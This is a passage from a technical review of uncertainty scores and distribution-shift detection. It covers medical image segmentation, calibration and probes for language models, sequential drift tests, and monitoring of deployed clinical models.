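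The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Maganti reports two ROC-AUC values, 0.722 and 0.838, for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes on undamaged images. The difference between them is as large as the drop itself. Real changes of dataset did less harm. On two other collections of retina photographs, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while ROC-AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

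Maganti considers a ROC-AUC of 0.655 too unreliable for choosing individual pixels but still useful for deciding which images a person should check first. Maganti suggests monitoring ROC-AUC on a small labelled sample and switching to flagging whole images when it falls below about 0.70. The experiment didn't test how well the score ranks whole images after such damage. With an average Dice of 0.186, sending every image to a person is probably safer.

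Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, provide better evidence for ranking whole images under a less extreme shift. They argue that flagging voxels saves a specialist little work, because the specialist still has to look at the entire scan. Their score estimates the Dice score from the network's own probabilities. If p_j is the predicted lesion probability of voxel j, and y_j is 1 if the network labels it as lesion and 0 otherwise, the score is

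SDC = 2 Σ_j p_j y_j / Σ_j (p_j + y_j)

Averaging confidence over all voxels can mislead, because most of them are obviously healthy. Suppose a network marks 100 voxels in one scan with a probability of 0.55 each and 2,000 in another with a probability of 0.9 each, and gives every other voxel a probability of zero. If each scan has a million voxels, average confidence is slightly higher for the first scan (99.996% against 99.98%). SDC is 0.71 for the first scan and 0.95 for the second, so it correctly rates the first outline as less reliable.

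Borges and colleagues tested SDC on a U-Net for the multiple sclerosis task, with Ljubljana's 25 scans as the shifted data. SDC ranked the scans almost as well as a perfect score would. On this and two other shifted datasets, rejecting enough low-scoring images raised the average Dice of the rest to the in-domain level. Choosing the right threshold required true labels, and SDC can't flag a lesion that the network confidently labels as healthy tissue.

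## Language models: uncertainty when prompts differ from the training data

A large language model first learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example requests and answers. Outsiders usually can't inspect the full training data, so they can't tell whether a prompt lies outside it, whereas the weather researchers knew that snowy climates were shifted because they had held them back. Researchers therefore define shift against a smaller dataset that they can inspect, which may be the fine-tuning set, a calibration set (the questions used to adjust a confidence score), or the prompts that a service received earlier.

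A prompt can count as shifted under one definition but not another. For example, a tax question in Indonesian may be new to a service whose users have so far written in English, even though the model's initial training data included plenty of Indonesian.

### How much users' prompts change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) define shift relative to the fine-tuning set. Their data come from WildChat, a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 English conversations and divided them separately by time into 12 periods, by user into eight groups (based on when people started and how often they wrote), and by location into nine regions, such as California and Tokyo. They fine-tuned three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on some parts of the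 data and tested them on others.

Their main measure of distance, MAUVE, compares two sets of prompts:

1. The researchers take 1,000 prompts from the training data and 1,000 from the test data.
2. The language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, the average of its last-layer features over the tokens.
3. MAUVE groups similar lists together and computes the share of each set that falls into each group. This gives two distributions, P and Q.
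4. It measures the KL divergence between these distributions and mixtures of them, λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. The area under the resulting curve is the score.

A score near 1 means the two sets contain a similar mix of prompts, and a score near 0 means they differ greatly. Random samples of the English prompts scored 0.96.

To measure the effect on performance, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned a second model from the same base model on data that included the test period, user group or region, but not the test prompts. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two models' answers or declared a tie. The table shows the results for the model trained on shifted data, averaged over the three base models.

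| Test prompts come from | MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%. This rate measures how often a model lost, not how much its accuracy fell, and two equally good models that never tied would each lose half the time. For later periods, the rival's lead was only seven percentage points.

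MAUVE poorly predicted which kind of shift did the most harm. Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, but the loss rate was twice as high for shifts between user groups. This may be partly because the rival model for a later period was also trained on the earlier periods, so the two models had learned from similar data. MAUVE distance was more informative within one kind of shift. Both the distance and the loss rate grew as the training data became older, and a model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of the time on California's, which were unusually similar to Tokyo's.

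A win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for models that share a base and a training procedure. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of regions in both directions, so better training answers in one region can't explain the low rate. The result depends on a single AI judge, so it would be worth repeating with human ratings.

They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the fine-tuned model assigns lower probability to the new prompts. It barely changed under some of the shifts. For new user groups it was slightly lower than for random samples (0.0075 against 0.0086 on the paper's scale), despite the 87% loss rate. They suspect that the model's initial training included so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning data covered a prompt.

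### Scores for a model's answers

Most uncertainty scores for language models concern the answer instead of the prompt. *Token probability*, usually averaged over the answer's tokens as in translation, is the cheapest because the model computes it anyway. A variant asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

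If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, its confidence is 0.75.

*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. For example, suppose a model gives eight answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
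| "It is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The city of Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |

If every wording counts as a separate answer, the shares are 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 2/8, and their entropy is 1.32 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves shares of 6/8 and 2/8, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. This second value is the *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. It describes the model's uncertainty about the question, whereas sampling agreement gives a confidence for each answer, here 75% for Canberra and 25% for Sydney.

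A smaller language model can do the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. "Paris" implies "a city in France", but not the reverse, so they belong in separate groups. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that such a check takes at most 3% of the computation needed to generate one answer. Most of the computation goes into generating the repeated answers.

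*Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but models often report near-certainty whether they are right or wrong.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. If f is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

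P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · f + b)))

It learns the weights w and the constant b from answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it needs only one answer per question.

Zollo and colleagues compared several of these scores on 36 combinations of models and datasets. Agreement among 100 sampled answers separated right from wrong answers with an average ROC-AUC of 83.6%, compared with 65.5% for token probability and 63.5% for stated confidence. They tried ten prompts for stated confidence and kept the best, so a poorly worded prompt is unlikely to explain its low ROC-AUC.

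### Probes outside their training domain

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 19 kinds of features from five language models. On familiar data, simple linear probes on raw activations or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers gave most of the benefit.

The features that performed best on familiar data often did not perform best under shift. For Qwen-3-8B, the researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others with either the same answer format or a different one, such as multiple choice instead of short answers. The table shows ROC-AUC for detecting errors.

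| Features used by the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 82.1% | 54.7% |
| Activations at the last token | 79.2% | 60.3% |
| Internal variance | 76.0% | 74.6% |

Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the activations vary between layers, and the average entropy of the tokens. A probe with so few inputs is less able to learn the peculiarities of one format.

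They also tested longer texts, in which models described people, books, cities and other subjects. An AI system split the texts into individual claims and judged whether each was correct. The next table compares a probe on last-token activations, trained on 256 claims from biographies, with token entropy, which needs no training. The new domains are seven other subjects and a second set of biographies.

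| Model | Probe, training domain | Probe, new domains | Entropy, training domain | Entropy, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 78.2% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 56.2% | 75.6% | 66.2% |

For Qwen, the probe led by 11 points in its own domain but trailed by six points elsewhere. For Gemma, it led by five points in its own domain and trailed by one elsewhere. But entropy's performance also fell by about nine points for Gemma and Llama, so a score can get worse under shift even if it has no training data of its own.

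The change of subject may explain only part of the drop. The AI judge had reference texts for the training biographies but not for the other domains, so label quality changed too. Qwen's probe fell to 64.7% even on the second set of biographies, which used different people and an almost identical prompt.

Training probes on a wider range of data helped. For Qwen, the best probe trained on all seven question datasets reached 68.7% on the new domains without any labels from them. This was about as good as entropy and slightly better than semantic entropy from five samples, which reached 66.8%.

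### Confidence across languages and subjects

ROC-AUC only tests the order of the scores. A user who reads "80% confident" also needs *calibration*, meaning that about 80% of such answers are correct. To measure calibration error, Zollo and colleagues sort the answers by confidence into 12 groups of equal size, then average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

This calibration method doesn't require correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the method checks whether the two answers match. A step function that never decreases then converts a raw score, such as token probability, into the agreement rate for calibration questions with similar scores. If the two answers matched on 60% of calibration questions with a token probability near 0.9, a new answer with that token probability gets a confidence of 60%. After calibration, the model needs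 to answer each new question only once.

One version of the method adjusts token probability directly, while the other first trains a probe to predict agreement and then adjusts the probe's output. The table shows calibration error, where lower is better.

| Test data | Raw token probability | Adjusted token probability | Adjusted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
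| Mathematics, different dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| General questions, same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| General questions, different dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Mathematics, different languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |

When the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, adjusted token probability was better overall, with an average error of 0.069 against 0.083 for the probe. Under shift, its error rose to 0.134, against 0.110 for the probe. When the mathematics dataset changed, it did worse than unadjusted token probability. This is probably because the same token probability corresponds to different agreement rates on different datasets, so a step function learned on one gives inaccurate estimates on another.

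The language test used eight languages, including English, Arabic and Indonesian. The researchers calibrated on one group, such as the Romance languages, and tested on the rest. Both versions still did better than raw token probability in this test.

The probe's resilience may not contradict the results of Srey and colleagues, because the two studies trained their probes for different tasks. Srey and colleagues' probes predicted correctness, while Zollo and colleagues' probe predicted agreement. The first had to rank errors, whereas the table shows whether the second's average confidence stayed realistic.

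Even perfect calibration to agreement does not guarantee calibration to the truth. At any reported confidence C,

|accuracy − C| ≤ |agreement − C| + |accuracy − agreement|

Suppose a group of answers has a confidence of 80%, an agreement rate of 75% and an accuracy of 60%. The 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy then consists of 5 points from imperfect calibration and 15 from answers that agree but are wrong. Zollo and colleagues prove that the first part shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions grows. The proof doesn't cover the second part, and it assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

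### Disputes over evaluation

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) object to treating calibration as the main test. As with the temperature forecasts, a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding errors. Calibration also depends on both the score and the dataset. A constant confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time, but 30 points too high on new prompts where it is right only 40% of the time.

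In one comparison, a version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 against 0.365). But its ROC-AUC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 59.1% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

They also propose testing whether a model's confidence follows the rules of probability. One test uses two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born. They argue that knowing who the director is should not make a model less confident in its answer. Confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers broke this rule on 31% of questions.

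A person with coherent beliefs can fail this test, so it is less decisive than it appears. Someone may be 90% sure that a film's director is a particular woman born in France, and so at least 90% sure that the answer is France. If they learn that the director is actually someone they have never heard of, they should become less confident about the birthplace. Some of the 31% may therefore come from models that were wrong about the first step rather than from incoherent beliefs.

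In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the usual methods only group a model's answers and treat stable answers as true. If all eight answers in the earlier example had been "Sydney", semantic entropy would have been zero. An ensemble has a similar problem when all its members make the same mistake. Chen, Da and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on settings the user chooses, and they call for checks against facts outside the model.

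Zollo and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, although their paper wasn't written as a reply. Their ROC-AUC of 83.6% shows that agreement often indicates correctness, and it exceeded the 73.2% of their version trained on correct answers. However, the average for the five Qwen3 models ranged from 90.3% on multilingual mathematics to 71.8% on WebQuestions, a set of general questions. Zollo and colleagues accept that their method will also fail when a model is consistently wrong. Agreement therefore can't guarantee that an answer is correct, but it can still help rank answers.

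As in translation, uncertainty can also come from a request that is ambiguous or has several acceptable answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty methods on five models and finds that the methods perform consistently worse when uncertainty comes from these sources in addition to missing knowledge. In such cases, a high uncertainty score may be a reason to ask a clarifying question instead of warning about an error.

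### Uncertain answers and unfamiliar prompts

Error detection and shift detection are separate tasks for language models too. A model can give an uncertain answer to a familiar kind of trivia question, and a confident, correct answer to a simple sum in a language new to the service. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* lists four things that uncertainty scores can help predict: whether an answer is correct, whether it is grounded, whether it is faithful, and whether the request is underspecified. None of these shows whether the prompt resembles earlier traffic, which requires a comparison with that traffic.

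| Score | What it can help detect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Doubt about the answer or its wording | One answer and its token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | Doubt about which answer to give | Several answers |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model reports | One extra reply |
| Probe for correctness | Likely errors on data similar to its training data | Marked answers and access to activations |
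| Perplexity of the prompt | Text that the model finds surprising | Token probabilities for the prompt |
| Distance from earlier prompts | Prompts unlike the earlier traffic | Stored prompts or their features |

Distance from the training data may be a poor guide to errors. Srey and colleagues tested a probe that used the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's activations and those of correct training answers. It predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 56.1% on new datasets with the same format and 45.8% on those with a different format. The distance might still have detected the change in format, but the researchers tested only whether it predicted errors.

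MAUVE measures the change in traffic more directly, but it compares whole sets of prompts. It can therefore show that a service's users now ask for different things, but not which prompts are new.

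## From single scores to an alarm on a deployed model

An alarm on a deployed model can flag one input or a whole stream of inputs. Either kind needs a threshold, which engineers usually set using only in-domain scores because they rarely have examples of the shift the model will face.

### Thresholds and rare shifts

Suppose an engineer has scores for 999 in-domain inputs that the model did not train on, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. The threshold is the 100th highest of these scores. A new in-domain input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it scores above the threshold with probability 100/1,000, or 10%. This works for any score without ties, as long as the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999.

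Most flags are wrong when shifted inputs are rare. If 1% of a million inputs are shifted, a detector that flags 80% of the shifted inputs and 10% of the in-domain ones raises 8,000 correct flags and 99,000 false ones, so only about 7.5% of its flags are right.

This detector is reasonably good. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, its ROC-AUC is 93%. Raising the threshold until half of the flagged inputs are actually shifted would cut the share of shifted inputs it catches from 80% to about 25%.

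### Pooling weak scores

When a shift affects most inputs, as when a fleet of cars moves to a new city, pooling the scores works much better. For normal scores with equal variance,

ROC-AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The near-chance ROC-AUC of 52.8% on the Shifts vehicle data corresponds to a d of about 0.1. The average of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, or 0.02 for 2,500 inputs. The difference of 0.1 is then five standard errors, so a score that is almost useless for one vehicle can reveal the new city with near certainty.

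This calculation assumes the in-domain average is known exactly. If that average is also estimated from 2,500 inputs, the difference is only 3.5 standard errors. It also assumes that every input in the batch is shifted. If only 1% are, the average moves by about 0.001 standard deviations, and reaching five standard errors would take about 25 million inputs.

Above all, the scores must be independent. Suppose the 2,500 vehicles come from 100 scenes with 25 vehicles each, and scores within a scene have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times as large as it would be with independent scores. The batch gives only as much information about the average as about 430 independent vehicles would, and the difference is now only two standard errors. The average can also move for a harmless reason, such as a smaller share of parked cars.

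### Batch tests

An average can miss changes in the rest of the distribution. A *two-sample test* asks more generally whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on images, and the best one overall used the classifier's own outputs:

1. Run a set of in-domain images and a batch of new images through the classifier, and keep the softmax probabilities.
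2. For each class, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its probability in the two sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test converts this gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large without a shift.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and K is the number of classes. This *Bonferroni correction* allows for the K chances of a false alarm. With ten classes and an α of 5%, the limit is 0.5%.

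The table shows how often three of the tests detected simulated shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, by the number of new images.

| What the test compares | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Verdicts of a classifier trained to tell new images from old | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

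The averages hide large differences between shifts. The first test detected slight noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

Engineers still use tests of this kind, but some common settings fail on small batches. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without any shift. One was the *population stability index* (PSI), which is popular in industry. It divides a feature's values into bins and computes

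PSI = Σ_b (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b/p_b)

where p_b and q_b are the shares of old and new data in bin b. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. With ten bins, chance alone gives a PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 for a batch of 50, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2.

The KS test raised false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

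### Tests that run continuously

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days. *Sequential tests* control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the user can check them after every input. In *What Changed?* (2026), a sequential test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real changes.

Many of these tests work like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use this procedure:

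1. Start with a wealth of 1 and a fixed reference set of in-domain scores.
2. Before each new input, choose a bet η between −1 and 1. A positive η is a bet on a high score.
3. Compute p, the share of reference scores at or below the new score.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε].
5. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The term ε allows for sampling error in the reference set, and κ = 1/(½ + ε) is a scaling factor. For 1,000 reference scores, an ε of 0.043 is large enough for at least 95% of possible reference sets. With this ε, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.33 if the new score is at the 90th percentile, by 0.96 at the median and by 0.59 at the 10th percentile. Eleven scores in a row at the 90th percentile would raise the wealth above 20, the alarm level for an α of 5%.

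If nothing has changed, no bet is profitable on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. Including the 5% chance of an unrepresentative reference set raises the overall limit to 9.75%.

A wealth process built from ranks like p is called a *conformal martingale*. The original versions add each new score to the reference set, so after a shift, the shifted scores gradually fill that set and make later ones look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this, but *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows that it makes the ranks depend on each other. For example, nine reference scores leave ten gaps, and the first in-domain input falls in the top gap with 10% probability. If it does, that gap is probably wide, so the probability for the next input rises to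 2/11, or 18%. Kuang and Xia compute these probabilities exactly and use them to set fair odds, which keeps the overall limit at 5%.

Kuang and Xia also point out that a bet on high or low scores misses a symmetric change in spread, because p still averages ½. They therefore put half the wealth on direction and half on distance from ½.

Late shifts also take longer to detect, because a gambler who keeps placing the same bet loses wealth while nothing changes and then has to win it back. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times, so some of it is still intact when the shift comes. They tested this with the entropy of an image classifier on 8,000 clean photographs followed by heavily corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference scores, the median delay was 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for an earlier test that also used a fixed reference set.

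The guarantee requires in-domain scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show how badly the guarantee can fail when they are not. They monitored the errors of forecasts that each cover the next 96 time steps. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one large error tends to follow another. In simulations without shift, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the simulated forecaster was fixed and correct, but it leaves far fewer scores to test.

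Time order causes problems in real data too. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two datasets in their original order. The causes included dependence between neighbouring records and gradual change already present in the data. Setting thresholds on data in time order removed the false alarms but left almost no ability to detect the corruption the researchers had added.

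### Alarms about harmless changes

A correct alarm can still be useless if the shift does no harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed six shifts that cannot affect a chest X-ray classifier's outputs. The last layer computes five outputs, z = Wh + b, from 1,024 features h. Adding a vector δ to h leaves z unchanged if Wδ = 0, and such vectors span 1,019 of the 1,024 dimensions. A monitor on the features detected all six shifts, while a monitor on the outputs detected none.

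They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The change in the average predicted probability estimated this harm best, while neither feature-based measure beat always guessing the average harm. But one of the feature-based measures best ranked losses in ROC-AUC, so the right monitor depends on the kind of harm. Both classifiers performed poorly even on the unaltered X-rays, which limits how far the results apply to a good model.

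*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that is meant to raise an alarm only if accuracy falls. D3M gives a classifier a Bayesian last layer, which can produce many alternative sets of predictions for a new batch. It finds the set that disagrees most often with the main predictions and records the disagreement rate. It does the same for many in-domain batches of equal size, and raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is in the top 10% of the in-domain rates.

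The table shows how often several methods used 50 unlabelled inputs to detect each of three shifts that reduce accuracy. The shifted data are heart-disease records from other hospitals, a newer collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital.

| Method | Heart records | New photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
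| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new photographs closely resemble the old ones, and the distance score missed them almost completely. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better than D3M on two of the three shifts, but it needs the training data and extra training during monitoring. D3M's result on the heart records also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

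D3M was also tested on hospital records. It raised few alarms for a model that predicts deaths, which was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little accuracy in later years. It did raise alarms when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, where performance fell clearly. Like any score based on disagreement, D3M can miss a shift if all the alternative models make the same mistake on the new data.

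*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) continuously tests for shifts that raise a model's error, without needing labels. It trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors, then monitors these estimates with a threshold calibrated to control false alarms.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, which is correct if the model is still calibrated. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), a refinement from 2022, doesn't need calibrated confidence. For a classifier that is 90% accurate in-domain, ATC picks the confidence level that 90% of in-domain inputs exceed. If only 70% of a new batch exceeds it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Other methods use the rate at which separately trained models agree. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence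 with how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

These estimates can be useful without being exact. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses one to correct the confidence of models that classify the nodes of a network. Under simulated shifts, this halved the calibration gap left by a standard correction that assumes accuracy hasn't changed, but the method overshot on two benchmark datasets. The paper notes that ATC and agreement methods were designed and tested mainly for covariate shift in images and text. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural shifts even for ordinary inputs.

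No such method can work for every shift. Let f be a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, and consider two possible worlds with the same inputs:

World A: y = f(x), so accuracy is 100%

World B: y = 1 − f(x), so accuracy is 0%

Two deployments can have identical inputs but different labels, so that a model is 100% accurate in one and 0% accurate in the other. A method that has no access to labels must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so its estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in at least one of them. Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

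### Evidence from deployed models

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recomputed the algorithm's scores for 27.8 million observations. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years, adding about 18,000 false positives.

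Most of this fall seems to come from a lower base rate. The share of all patients with one of the outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the algorithm's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, this alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%.

Kolla and colleagues also found clear shifts in 19 of the algorithm's input variables, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when its performance also fell. An alarm on the inputs might well have gone off at the right time. But retraining the algorithm without the shifted variables did not reduce the drop in performance, so knowing which inputs had changed did not show how to fix the algorithm.

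Some of the most useful monitoring at the Mayo Clinic was very simple. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Their team uses KS tests on image settings and patient characteristics, and receives alerts about new scanner models. But the team found two of the failures they report because an algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. An uncertainty score can't detect this, because the model makes no predictions.

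Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated deployment on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Like Rabanser and colleagues, they compared a classifier's outputs on old and new data. They found no shift when they tested the pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window they detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. Whether a temporary shift triggers an alarm can thus depend on the window. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which also covers the start of the pandemic, found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

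Such monitoring is not yet routine. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians' checks on deployed models are often manual, infrequent and based on average results, which can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

### Choosing a response

For a single doubtful input, the model can abstain or pass the case to a person. Passing cases on requires enough reviewers. In the base-rate example, they would receive 107,000 of every million inputs, and more than nine in ten of those would be familiar. An error detector is usually better than a shift detector at selecting cases for review. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* takes this approach, using an ensemble to show physicians how far to trust each prediction about a possible brain haemorrhage.

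After an alarm on a whole stream, the best next step is usually to label some inputs, because the labels show whether the shift is harmful. If accuracy is 80%, labeling 100 randomly chosen inputs estimates it with a standard error of four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues instead label the inputs that look most typical of the new data. This finds problems sooner, but it can exaggerate the average loss if those inputs are also the hardest. Labels can be slow to arrive. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* notes that confirming a diagnosis may mean following a patient for several years.

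Retraining is the riskiest response to automate. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that if the labels have only become noisier, a flexible model trained on a few of them may learn the noise. Han and colleagues tested a system that continually corrected the forecasts of a frozen model, with realistic delays before outcomes arrived. The corrected forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

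In the Toronto simulation, by contrast, updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best results came from retraining on the previous 60 days of records, after allowing time for outcomes to arrive. Training for longer made the model overfit the recent data and forget what it had learned before.
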